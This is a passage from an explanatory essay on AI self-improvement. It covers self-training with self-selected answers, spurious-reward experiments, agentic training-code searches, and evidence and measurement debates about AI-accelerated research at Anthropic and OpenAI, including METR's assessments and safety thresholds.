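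The models judged their own changes, with no outside test during the search, so a decision to stop doesn't show that no improvements were left. If one attempt in ten helps, an agent that stops after three attempts will find an improvement only 27% of the time. An agent that never stops will get worse on average with each round if it is below the net-gain threshold. Two models that propose equally good changes could therefore get very different results from self-modification, depending on when they stop.

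## Experiments on models trained on their own output

Self-training changes a language model's weights by training it on its own answers, whereas an agent that edits its scaffold leaves the weights unchanged. The model generates many answers to a set of questions, and a test or the model itself selects the better ones. Training on these makes the model more likely to produce similar answers, and the new model can then repeat the process.

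### Selecting answers to train on

Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 270 of the 300 right ones and 140 of the 700 wrong ones. These 410 answers become the training data, and about 66% of them are correct. A model that learned to match that accuracy would go from 30% to about 66%.

A judge no better than chance accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. If a model produces 300 right answers and 700 wrong ones, and the judge accepts half of each, the training data contains 150 right answers and 350 wrong ones, which is still 30% correct. The model won't learn which answers are right, however long it trains on this data.

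The judge only has to be more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. The requirement was stricter in the earlier example of the net-gain threshold, where a fairly good judge still accepted enough harmful edits to make the system worse. Harmful edits accumulate, whereas training data only has to be better than the model's current average.

The accuracy of the training data still depends on the starting model. The judge in the example always multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 4.5. A model that is right 3% of the time would get training data that is 12% correct, and one that is right 90% of the time would get data that is 98% correct. The gain is largest for a model that starts at about 32%, because a weaker model produces too few right answers for the judge to select and a stronger one has less room to improve.

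### The generation-verification gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much selection helps before any training. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the selected answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. In the example, the gap is 36 points. Measuring it separately is useful because training can also raise a score in less interesting ways, such as teaching the model the required answer format.

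Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on school and competition mathematics. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged them itself. The researchers measured the gap, which is the accuracy gained by favouring the answers the model judged better. The smallest Qwen models, with 0.5 billion weights, and Llama 2, with 7 billion, had a gap of zero or less with nearly every method of judging, although they got some questions right. Larger models generally had a positive gap. With some methods, the relative gap, which is the gap divided by the room left for improvement, rose steadily with the computation used in pre-training. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same amount to the relative gap.

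A rising relative gap doesn't prove that larger models are better judges. The same judge from the example produces a relative gap of 51% for a model that starts at 30% and 76% for one that starts at 90%. Experiments in which one model judged another's answers provide better evidence. More capable judges produced larger gaps when the model writing the answers stayed the same, but more capable writers produced smaller gaps when the judge stayed the same, because their mistakes were harder to spot. Both effects are present when a model judges its own answers.

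The threshold also depends on how the model judges its answers. In one comparison, the smallest Qwen2 model had a gap of less than 1 point when it wrote out an assessment of each answer, but 3.4 points when the score was the probability it gave to the word "Correct".

On trivia questions, Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights all had gaps below 1 point, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Small Sudoku puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, yet only the largest models had a substantial gap. The 72-billion-weight Qwen2 model solved 9% of the puzzles, and 26% of the answers it selected were right. Song and colleagues suggest that models see plenty of checked mathematics in pre-training but few checked Sudoku puzzles.

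Later work supports the basic idea, though one result complicates it. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes Self-Verified Distillation, in which a model improved at mathematics, science and programming by filtering its own answers to questions that came without solutions. But the survey also describes a method that improved a model's programming with no judge at all. The model trained on samples it had generated with unlikely words excluded, which is a crude form of selection. Nobody yet knows how far gains of this kind can go.

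### Reasoning habits

Two models of the same size can get very different results from the same training, even when the evaluator makes no mistakes. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, each with 3 billion weights, on the arithmetic game Countdown, using reinforcement learning with a reward for correct solutions. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

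Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, backtracking from failed attempts, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already did all four more often than Llama, and its scores rose as checking and backtracking became more common. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights had more of these habits than the smaller Llama but still rarely backtracked, so size alone doesn't produce them.

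To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama briefly on worked examples that showed them. The same reinforcement learning then raised Llama's performance to Qwen's level or higher. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders left Llama at 30–35%, so the extra length didn't explain the improvement.

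Gandhi and colleagues also ran a more general version of the experiment with ordinary mathematical web pages. They selected pages that showed the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pre-training on the result. Llama again matched Qwen after reinforcement learning, while a version trained on pages without the habits improved little.

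These experiments are strong evidence that habits can determine whether self-training works. They don't show that Llama could have acquired the habits alone, since the first set of examples came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the rewritten pages from a larger Qwen model. The gap between the two families also varies between experiments. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments on Countdown, which used a different set-up, the 3-billion-parameter Llama did better after reinforcement learning than the Qwen model of the same size, so the set-up apparently matters as much as the family.

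### Random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that a model could improve at mathematics even when the rewards were useless. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
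| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards unrelated to correctness rarely helped Llama or OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data cutoff, the imperfect rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

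A coin toss carries no information about which answers are right, so the gain must come from the model or the training procedure. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much one update can raise a word's probability. The limit is a percentage of the current probability, so with a 20% limit, a word at 50% can rise by 10 percentage points, while a word at 1% can rise by only 0.2. Training might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

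Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. But if those rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have added only about 11.5 points, roughly half the gain from random rewards.

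Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had been trained on the test problems. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights did so in 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that useless rewards shift the model towards retrieving stored answers.

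Some of the improvement may also reflect a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format made Qwen's base models much worse at mathematics, so part of the apparent gain came from reversing that drop. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers with official or standardised results. They argue that training that improves reasoning should at least beat a simple prompt, which requires no training.

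But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too. They calculate that clipping makes a model's answers less varied but is too weak to teach it anything useful. In their account, a strong model has an advantage because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) leaves the question open, since the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules.

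### Three stages of readiness

The clearest evidence of a threshold comes from saved versions of one model. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took versions of OLMo-2 with 7 billion weights from different points in its training and gave each of them 500 steps of reinforcement learning. The test used newly generated arithmetic word problems. They found three stages:

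- **Dormant.** After 34 billion words or word pieces of pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards raised the average score by more than half a point.
- **Receptive.** After 3,896 billion, correct rewards raised it from 2.5% to 82% on average, while random rewards added only 4.3 points.
- **Autodidactic (self-taught).** Shortly after the model moved on to a final stage of selected, higher-quality data, random rewards raised its score from 13.5% to about 40% on average.

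The model's size never changed, and its current score poorly predicted how much training would improve it. Two versions that both scored 3.5% before training with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. How early this training worked also depended on the task. After the model had trained on 462 billion tokens (words or word pieces), correct rewards raised its score to 97.5% on questions about made-up facts but only 8.5% on the arithmetic problems.

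The third stage is much less secure than the second. The 40% figure is an average of eight runs, only four of which made large gains. Across twelve versions from the final stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. This instability might explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit in the finished OLMo-2.

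In another experiment, Mao and colleagues took two versions of a model, one from the end of pre-training and one from soon after the final stage of training began, and trained both on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the gains were 2.9 points for the earlier version and 13.7 for the later one. Both versions saw the same number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward, so that number can't explain why the later version gained more.

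The results also depended on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction seems to have prompted a way of working that the model already had, and some runs then happened to strengthen it.

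Training on random rewards, like adding random noise, is an undirected change to the weights. In one set of 16 runs, the average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run raised the model's score from 13.5% to 80%. A developer who kept only that run would have a much better model, but would need a test with correct answers to identify it.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Self-training might give a model new abilities, or it might only make it use existing ones more reliably. One way to tell is to compare its scores before and after training, both with one attempt per question and with many. For example, on a test of 100 questions, a model might have a 30% chance of solving each of 60 questions on any attempt and no chance of solving the other 40. It would score 18% with one attempt and about 60% with fifty. If training raises its success rate to 90% on 50 of those 60 questions but lowers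 it to zero on the other 10, its score with one attempt rises to 45%, while its score with fifty falls to 50% because it can now solve fewer questions.

Song and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a Qwen1.5 model with 7 billion weights on answers it had selected itself. Over successive rounds, the model improved when allowed a few attempts per question but got worse when allowed many. They suspect that it failed to recognise rare but correct answers, so training removed them.

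Reinforcement learning with correct rewards may go further. Wu and colleagues report that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on fresh arithmetic problems above the original model's upper limit. On MATH-500, they treat the original model's score with 16 attempts as a plausible upper limit. That limit is low, since a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has only about a 15% chance of solving it within 16. Passing such a limit could mean that training made rare successes common.

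The large gains from correct rewards in the receptive stage also seem to come more from existing skill than from new knowledge. It seems unlikely that a model could learn arithmetic almost from scratch in 500 steps, and the same training barely improved the dormant version. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on random rewards may only have learned a better way of choosing its words. Gandhi and colleagues argue more generally that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in successful attempts. A model that never solves a certain kind of problem therefore produces no successes for the training to reward.

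The distinction matters less over a long sequence of steps. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a ten-step problem in about 3% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Greater reliability on familiar steps can thus let a model solve harder problems, and solutions that pass a trustworthy test can become new training data. But the survey by Chen and colleagues cites a class of search procedures that models can carry out but can't learn from written examples of the reasoning.

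### Why repeated rounds stall or do damage

If the judge in the first example made independent mistakes in each round, a second round would raise the model from 66% to 90%, and a third to 98%. If it instead always accepted the same wrong answers, the model would produce only answers that the judge accepts after one round, and 34% of them would be wrong. A second round would then change nothing, because the judge would accept every answer.

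Real models seem closer to the second case. Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds with Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion weights, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the large models as in the small ones. Greater capability can make the gap larger, but it didn't increase the number of useful rounds.

Further training can also make a model worse. According to work reviewed by Chen and colleagues, rewarding a model for its confidence strengthens the mistakes it makes most confidently. Training can fail even when a reliable test supplies correct rewards. In one study of programming, the share of problems solved rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero. Limiting how far the model could move from its earlier state didn't prevent this.

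In self-play, the model writes the questions as well as the answers, so it has a supply of new problems at the edge of its ability. This works well where a program can check the answers, as in formal mathematics. Training normally ends in collapse without strict control over which data enters it, or without rewards tied to a real check. Outside information can restart a stalled process. In an experiment on repeated self-criticism with fixed weights, the amount of new content fell by 55% over ten rounds, but a single outside check in the third round got the models producing new content again.

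### A stronger and a weaker base model

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes to learn from, so self-training might help it less. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues tested this in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (October 2026) with two Qwen models of 27 billion weights. When an agent fails a task, their method has the model work out what went wrong and write up to 24 short examples of better behaviour. The method then uses those examples to train a small add-on to the weights, and the agent tries the task again. The original weights stay fixed, and the system saves the add-on for similar tasks.

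The table covers three benchmarks. GAIA is a set of research questions, Claw-Eval tests office work with software tools, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests command-line work.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.6: start (%) | Gain (points) | Failures fixed (%) | Qwen3.8: start (%) | Gain (points) | Failures fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 38.8 | 17.0 | 28 | 59.4 | 16.4 | 40 |
| Claw-Eval | 64.4 | 8.9 | 25 | 64.6 | 11.8 | 33 |
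| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 51.7 | 13.8 | 29 | 55.1 | 17.9 | 40 |

The newer model gained about as much as the older one. GAIA is the most informative benchmark because the two models' starting scores were close on the other two. On GAIA, Qwen3.8 had a third fewer failures to fix but fixed a larger share of them, so the two effects of capability roughly cancelled out.

The smaller differences are less certain. The older model's figures for Claw-Eval and Terminal-Bench are averages over three runs, and the other figures come from single runs. On Terminal-Bench, the older model's gain ranged from 9 to 18 points across runs. When Kansal and colleagues compared single runs of both models, the older one gained 15.5 to 18.0 points on the three benchmarks.

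The gains also include the benefit of retrying after a known failure. On GAIA, three independent attempts by the older model, with no learning, solved 10.9 percentage points more tasks than one attempt, so the lessons may have added only about six points. The lessons did have some lasting effect. When the older model returned to 185 tasks it had previously failed, it solved 18.9% of them on all three later occasions with its saved lessons, compared with 9.7% without them. The experiment didn't test whether the improved model then wrote better lessons, which would be necessary for progress to compound.

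## Evidence from AI development at the leading laboratories

Full training runs are too expensive for a leading laboratory to test thousands of changes on its largest models, but it can run thousands of small experiments and test the best ideas on larger models. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote autoresearch, expects AI agents to take over much of this work. Fortune (2026) quotes him describing a swarm of agents that tune small models and try the most promising ideas on larger ones, with people contributing "on the edges".

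### Small training experiments

In early 2026 Karpathy left autoresearch running for about two days on a small version of his language model nanochat. According to freeCodeCamp, the agent ran roughly 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that improved the model. Just under 3% of the experiments therefore produced an improvement, or about one every two and a half hours. Garry's List describes another run, with more computing power, that kept 29 of 276 changes, or about 11%.

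gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that 20 changes found by an agent together cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers. If all 20 contributed equally, each saved about 0.6%. Karpathy had already tuned the model carefully, so the easy gains were probably gone. The agent still found improvements within a small budget, but a search that required a gain of 1% per change might have found almost none.

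Some of the changes the agent kept may have improved the score only by luck. In one run, it kept a change that only replaced the random seed 42 with 137. The seed determines the random numbers that training starts from, so a better score with a new seed is not evidence of a better model design.

Small experiments can also miss good ideas, because some methods help only large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which each word passes through only part of the network. In his made-up numbers, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times as much computation. An agent that tested the idea only on small models would see a minor gain and might never try it on a large one.

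A harder test is to improve code that many people have already optimised. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, gave six models the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that the older models gained nothing, while the newer ones gained 1 to 1.5%. This looks like a budget threshold, since only the more capable models made progress on the same problem. These gains are much smaller than the 52-fold speedup that Claude Mythos Preview achieved on Anthropic's training code, probably because the speedrun's contestants had already found most of the large speedups.

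METR also compared what an AI and a person would have to spend to get the same improvement. It calls the point where the two costs are equal the "expenditure horizon". The AI is cheaper only below that point, so a model can be past the budget threshold for small improvements and still cost more than a person for large ones.

### Code written by Claude

Agents now do much of the programming at Anthropic. BestHub's *When AI Accelerates Its Own Development, Where Do New Bottlenecks Appear?* reports the company's figures for May 2026, when Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase and a typical engineer merged changes about eight times as often as in 2024.

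These figures don't measure who decided what to build. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments but remains far behind them at choosing goals. The company also says that by September Claude led 26% of its model research and development. This is a stronger claim than that Claude wrote most of the code, but it depends on what counts as leading a project. Extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, the writer Benjamin Todd concluded that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already does.

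An eightfold rise in code doesn't mean that research is eight times as fast. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out which combinations of circumstances could produce such a rise. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily researchers switch to work that uses more code when coding becomes faster. If coding becomes *g* times as fast and the speed of other work doesn't change, the ratio of code to other work rises by a factor of *g*^σ.

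When σ is small, each project needs code and other work in nearly fixed proportions. Faster coding then mostly frees time for the other work, so only an enormous speed-up in coding would produce eight times as much code. When σ is large, researchers move into projects that need a lot of code, and a modest speed-up is enough. The table shows three cases in which code output rises eightfold, assuming that researchers originally spent half their time coding and that the new code is as useful as the old.

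| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Speed-up in coding | Increase in research output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 2.9-fold |

The coding speed-up varies almost fivefold between these cases, yet research output per person rises slightly less than threefold in all of them. The actual gain could be smaller, because Claude might write longer code than a person would, or engineers might merge changes that weren't worth making before. Experiments also need computers, and faster coding doesn't provide more of them.

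Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate, reporting that Mythos made them about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines the literal meaning of that figure. Anthropic would have to do equally well if it gave up all AI and every technical employee instead worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

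The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026 the average self-reported productivity gain among users of Anthropic's best internal model had reached about twelvefold. METR treated these self-reports as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They came from informal polls that took little effort to answer, and a gain in one person's productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

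### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks working with Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training and computing power, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

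The public estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval doesn't cover every reasonable way of doing the calculation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other analysis choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR left two explanations open, that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

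The estimate also depends on which models are included. An earlier estimate, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, you could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. The newer internal models make it more likely that the increase is lasting, but they cover only a few months.

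METR guessed, based partly on the interviews and internal data, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, though METR was confident that training computation had not started to grow faster.

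AI helped mostly as an assistant. Models could not yet make very significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs that this could change soon. Anthropic is therefore closer to a large research organisation whose people and tools both keep changing than to a system that improves itself without people.

METR did not expect a lack of ideas, data or computing power to be a major obstacle to further progress over the following year. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of possible obstacles changed several times as it got more information.

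Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement in which he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. METR took no payment for the work, and Anthropic gave it free access to its models. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

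### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* measures progress differently, using pretraining loss, which is how badly a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). It gives the loss of OpenAI's base models on the company's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics.

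Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%. The figure is 40% at a loss of 0.91 and 47% at 0.76. Abilities at these three loss levels were very different, even though the probabilities are fairly close.

METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025. Ordinary scaling laws, which relate loss to the computation and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

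The comparison makes the earlier period look slow partly because OpenAI's progress then came mainly from post-training and from models that reason at length before they answer. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could also be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. For example, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer on average, they would be harder to predict, and the published losses could hide some of the earlier progress.

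Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds after pre-training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* includes his comparison of four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
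|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A laboratory's progress on loss and on benchmarks can therefore speed up at different times and for different reasons. The two companies measure loss on different test data, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared, not the heights, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes.

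Explanations for the two companies' progress also differ. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. METR thought AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. Both explanations could be right, since the first concerns pre-training at OpenAI and the second concerns benchmark scores at Anthropic.

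Kaplan adds that algorithmic progress (better training methods) has improved capabilities more than larger training runs have in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish made the same point about algorithmic progress and expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even without much larger training runs.

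However, finding better algorithms takes computation, because laboratories do it by running experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company could keep its final training runs the same size while using far more computation to search for better methods.

### Separating capability from staff and computers

None of these records shows what would happen if only the AI improved. Suppose rising difficulty would halve the speed of research each year, but growth in staff and computing power doubles it, so progress stays steady. If better AI also starts to double the speed each year, outsiders will see progress accelerate. But if the company stopped hiring and buying computers, the same improvements in AI would only keep the speed constant.

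METR found that training computation had not grown *faster*, but it was still growing, so this problem remains. Anthropic was also running more AI agents, which can speed up research even if each agent is no more capable. The speed-up therefore doesn't establish that the company's R_AI, the balance between AI's contribution and rising difficulty, is above 1.

AI progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to AI's help with research. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models. A change in training methods can produce such a burst of progress whether or not AI helped discover the change.

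A cleaner experiment would give an older and a newer model the same research problem, computers and human help. Anthropic's test with training code and METR's speedrun come close to this, and the newer models did better in both. Both tests use small, well-defined problems, so they are good evidence that capability improves the search, but they can't show how much it speeds up a whole laboratory.

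### Returns to software research

Whether AI research could accelerate without more computers depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Many models summarise this with a number called *r*, and Davidson, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, describes a common way to estimate it:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If doubling research inputs lets a laboratory train an equally good model with a quarter of the computation, efficiency has doubled twice, so *r* is 2. If efficiency rises by only about 40%, *r* is 0.5.

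Once AI does all the research, a doubling of efficiency lets the same computers do roughly twice as much research. For a laboratory with a fixed stock of computers, the compounding threshold is *r* = 1. Above it, each doubling takes less time than the last, while below it progress slows because the extra research doesn't keep up with the rising difficulty.

Past data can make *r* look too high, because laboratories were buying more computers at the same time. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the 2026 methods seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. But some of the 2026 methods may work especially well in larger runs. If the company tries them with only 10²⁵ operations, it might find that the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to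 match the result, which is a 2.5-fold gain without extra computation.

If research inputs tripled over the same year, the first figure gives an *r* of 1.10 and the second gives 0.83, so the company would seem to be above the threshold by the first calculation and below it by the second.

Davidson thinks the actual bias is small. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. He may be right, but even a small bias matters if *r* is close to 1. Companies haven't published the measurements that would show whether he is right, though he has asked them to.

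### Computers and researchers

Having many AI researchers may not help much if they have to wait for experiments. Suppose a laboratory can run 1,000 experiments a month and 3% of them succeed. If better AI raises the success rate to 30%, the laboratory gets 300 improvements from the same computers instead of 30. Raising the rate further can multiply that number by at most about 3.3, because the rate can't exceed 100%. After that, the AI has to find larger improvements or ways to test them with less compute.

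Economists describe this as a question of how well research labour can substitute for computing power. If it substitutes well, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of computers with more thought, for example by predicting an experiment's result instead of running it. If the two are complements, each is of little use without the other, and progress can't accelerate for long while the number of computers stays fixed.

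Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements in AI research. They got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Labour and computing power were substitutes in the first version, but complements in the second, which accounted for realistic experiments needing more computing power as the leading models grow. The answer therefore seems to depend on whether small experiments are enough to show what will improve large models. Karpathy's 20 changes carried over to a larger model, which favours the first version, but that model was still tiny by the standards of a leading laboratory.

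### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Laboratories' safety policies also include capability thresholds meant to trigger stronger precautions. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In its August 2026 public risk report, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold.

An unpublished version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

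In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been passed. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

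Such a threshold is hard to test because it concerns the speed of a whole company. In February 2026 Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, and METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support that claim. The later estimates are based on more data, but their uncertainty is far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2.

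A threshold of this type, like Burtsev's R_AI, depends on the company as well as the model. Crossing it doesn't show that progress is compounding, since research could settle at twice its old speed.

### Benchmarks and everyday research

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark results greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. A common measure of AI capability is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which this length is much shorter for everyday work than for benchmarks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete inside the company at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly than popular forecasts predicted.

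Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while much real work has unclear goals and no automatic test. METR partly accepts this criticism. It limits its estimate for Anthropic to well-specified tasks and says that the index could overstate real progress. It also says that many of the benchmarks are close to their maximum scores. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison.

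The criticism applies less to the kind of search that autoresearch does. An agent that tunes a training program has a clear goal and gets a score within minutes, so its work is more like a benchmark than ordinary office work. The criticism applies more to deciding which research directions deserve a large experiment, where a mistake can cost millions of dollars and results may take months.

Slow growth in the length of tasks that models can complete does not rule out a large effect on research. A model that handles only short tasks can still save a researcher many hours if there are enough of those tasks. But counting the hours saved can overestimate the effect, because people may spend them on work that does little for the final model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research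 are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.
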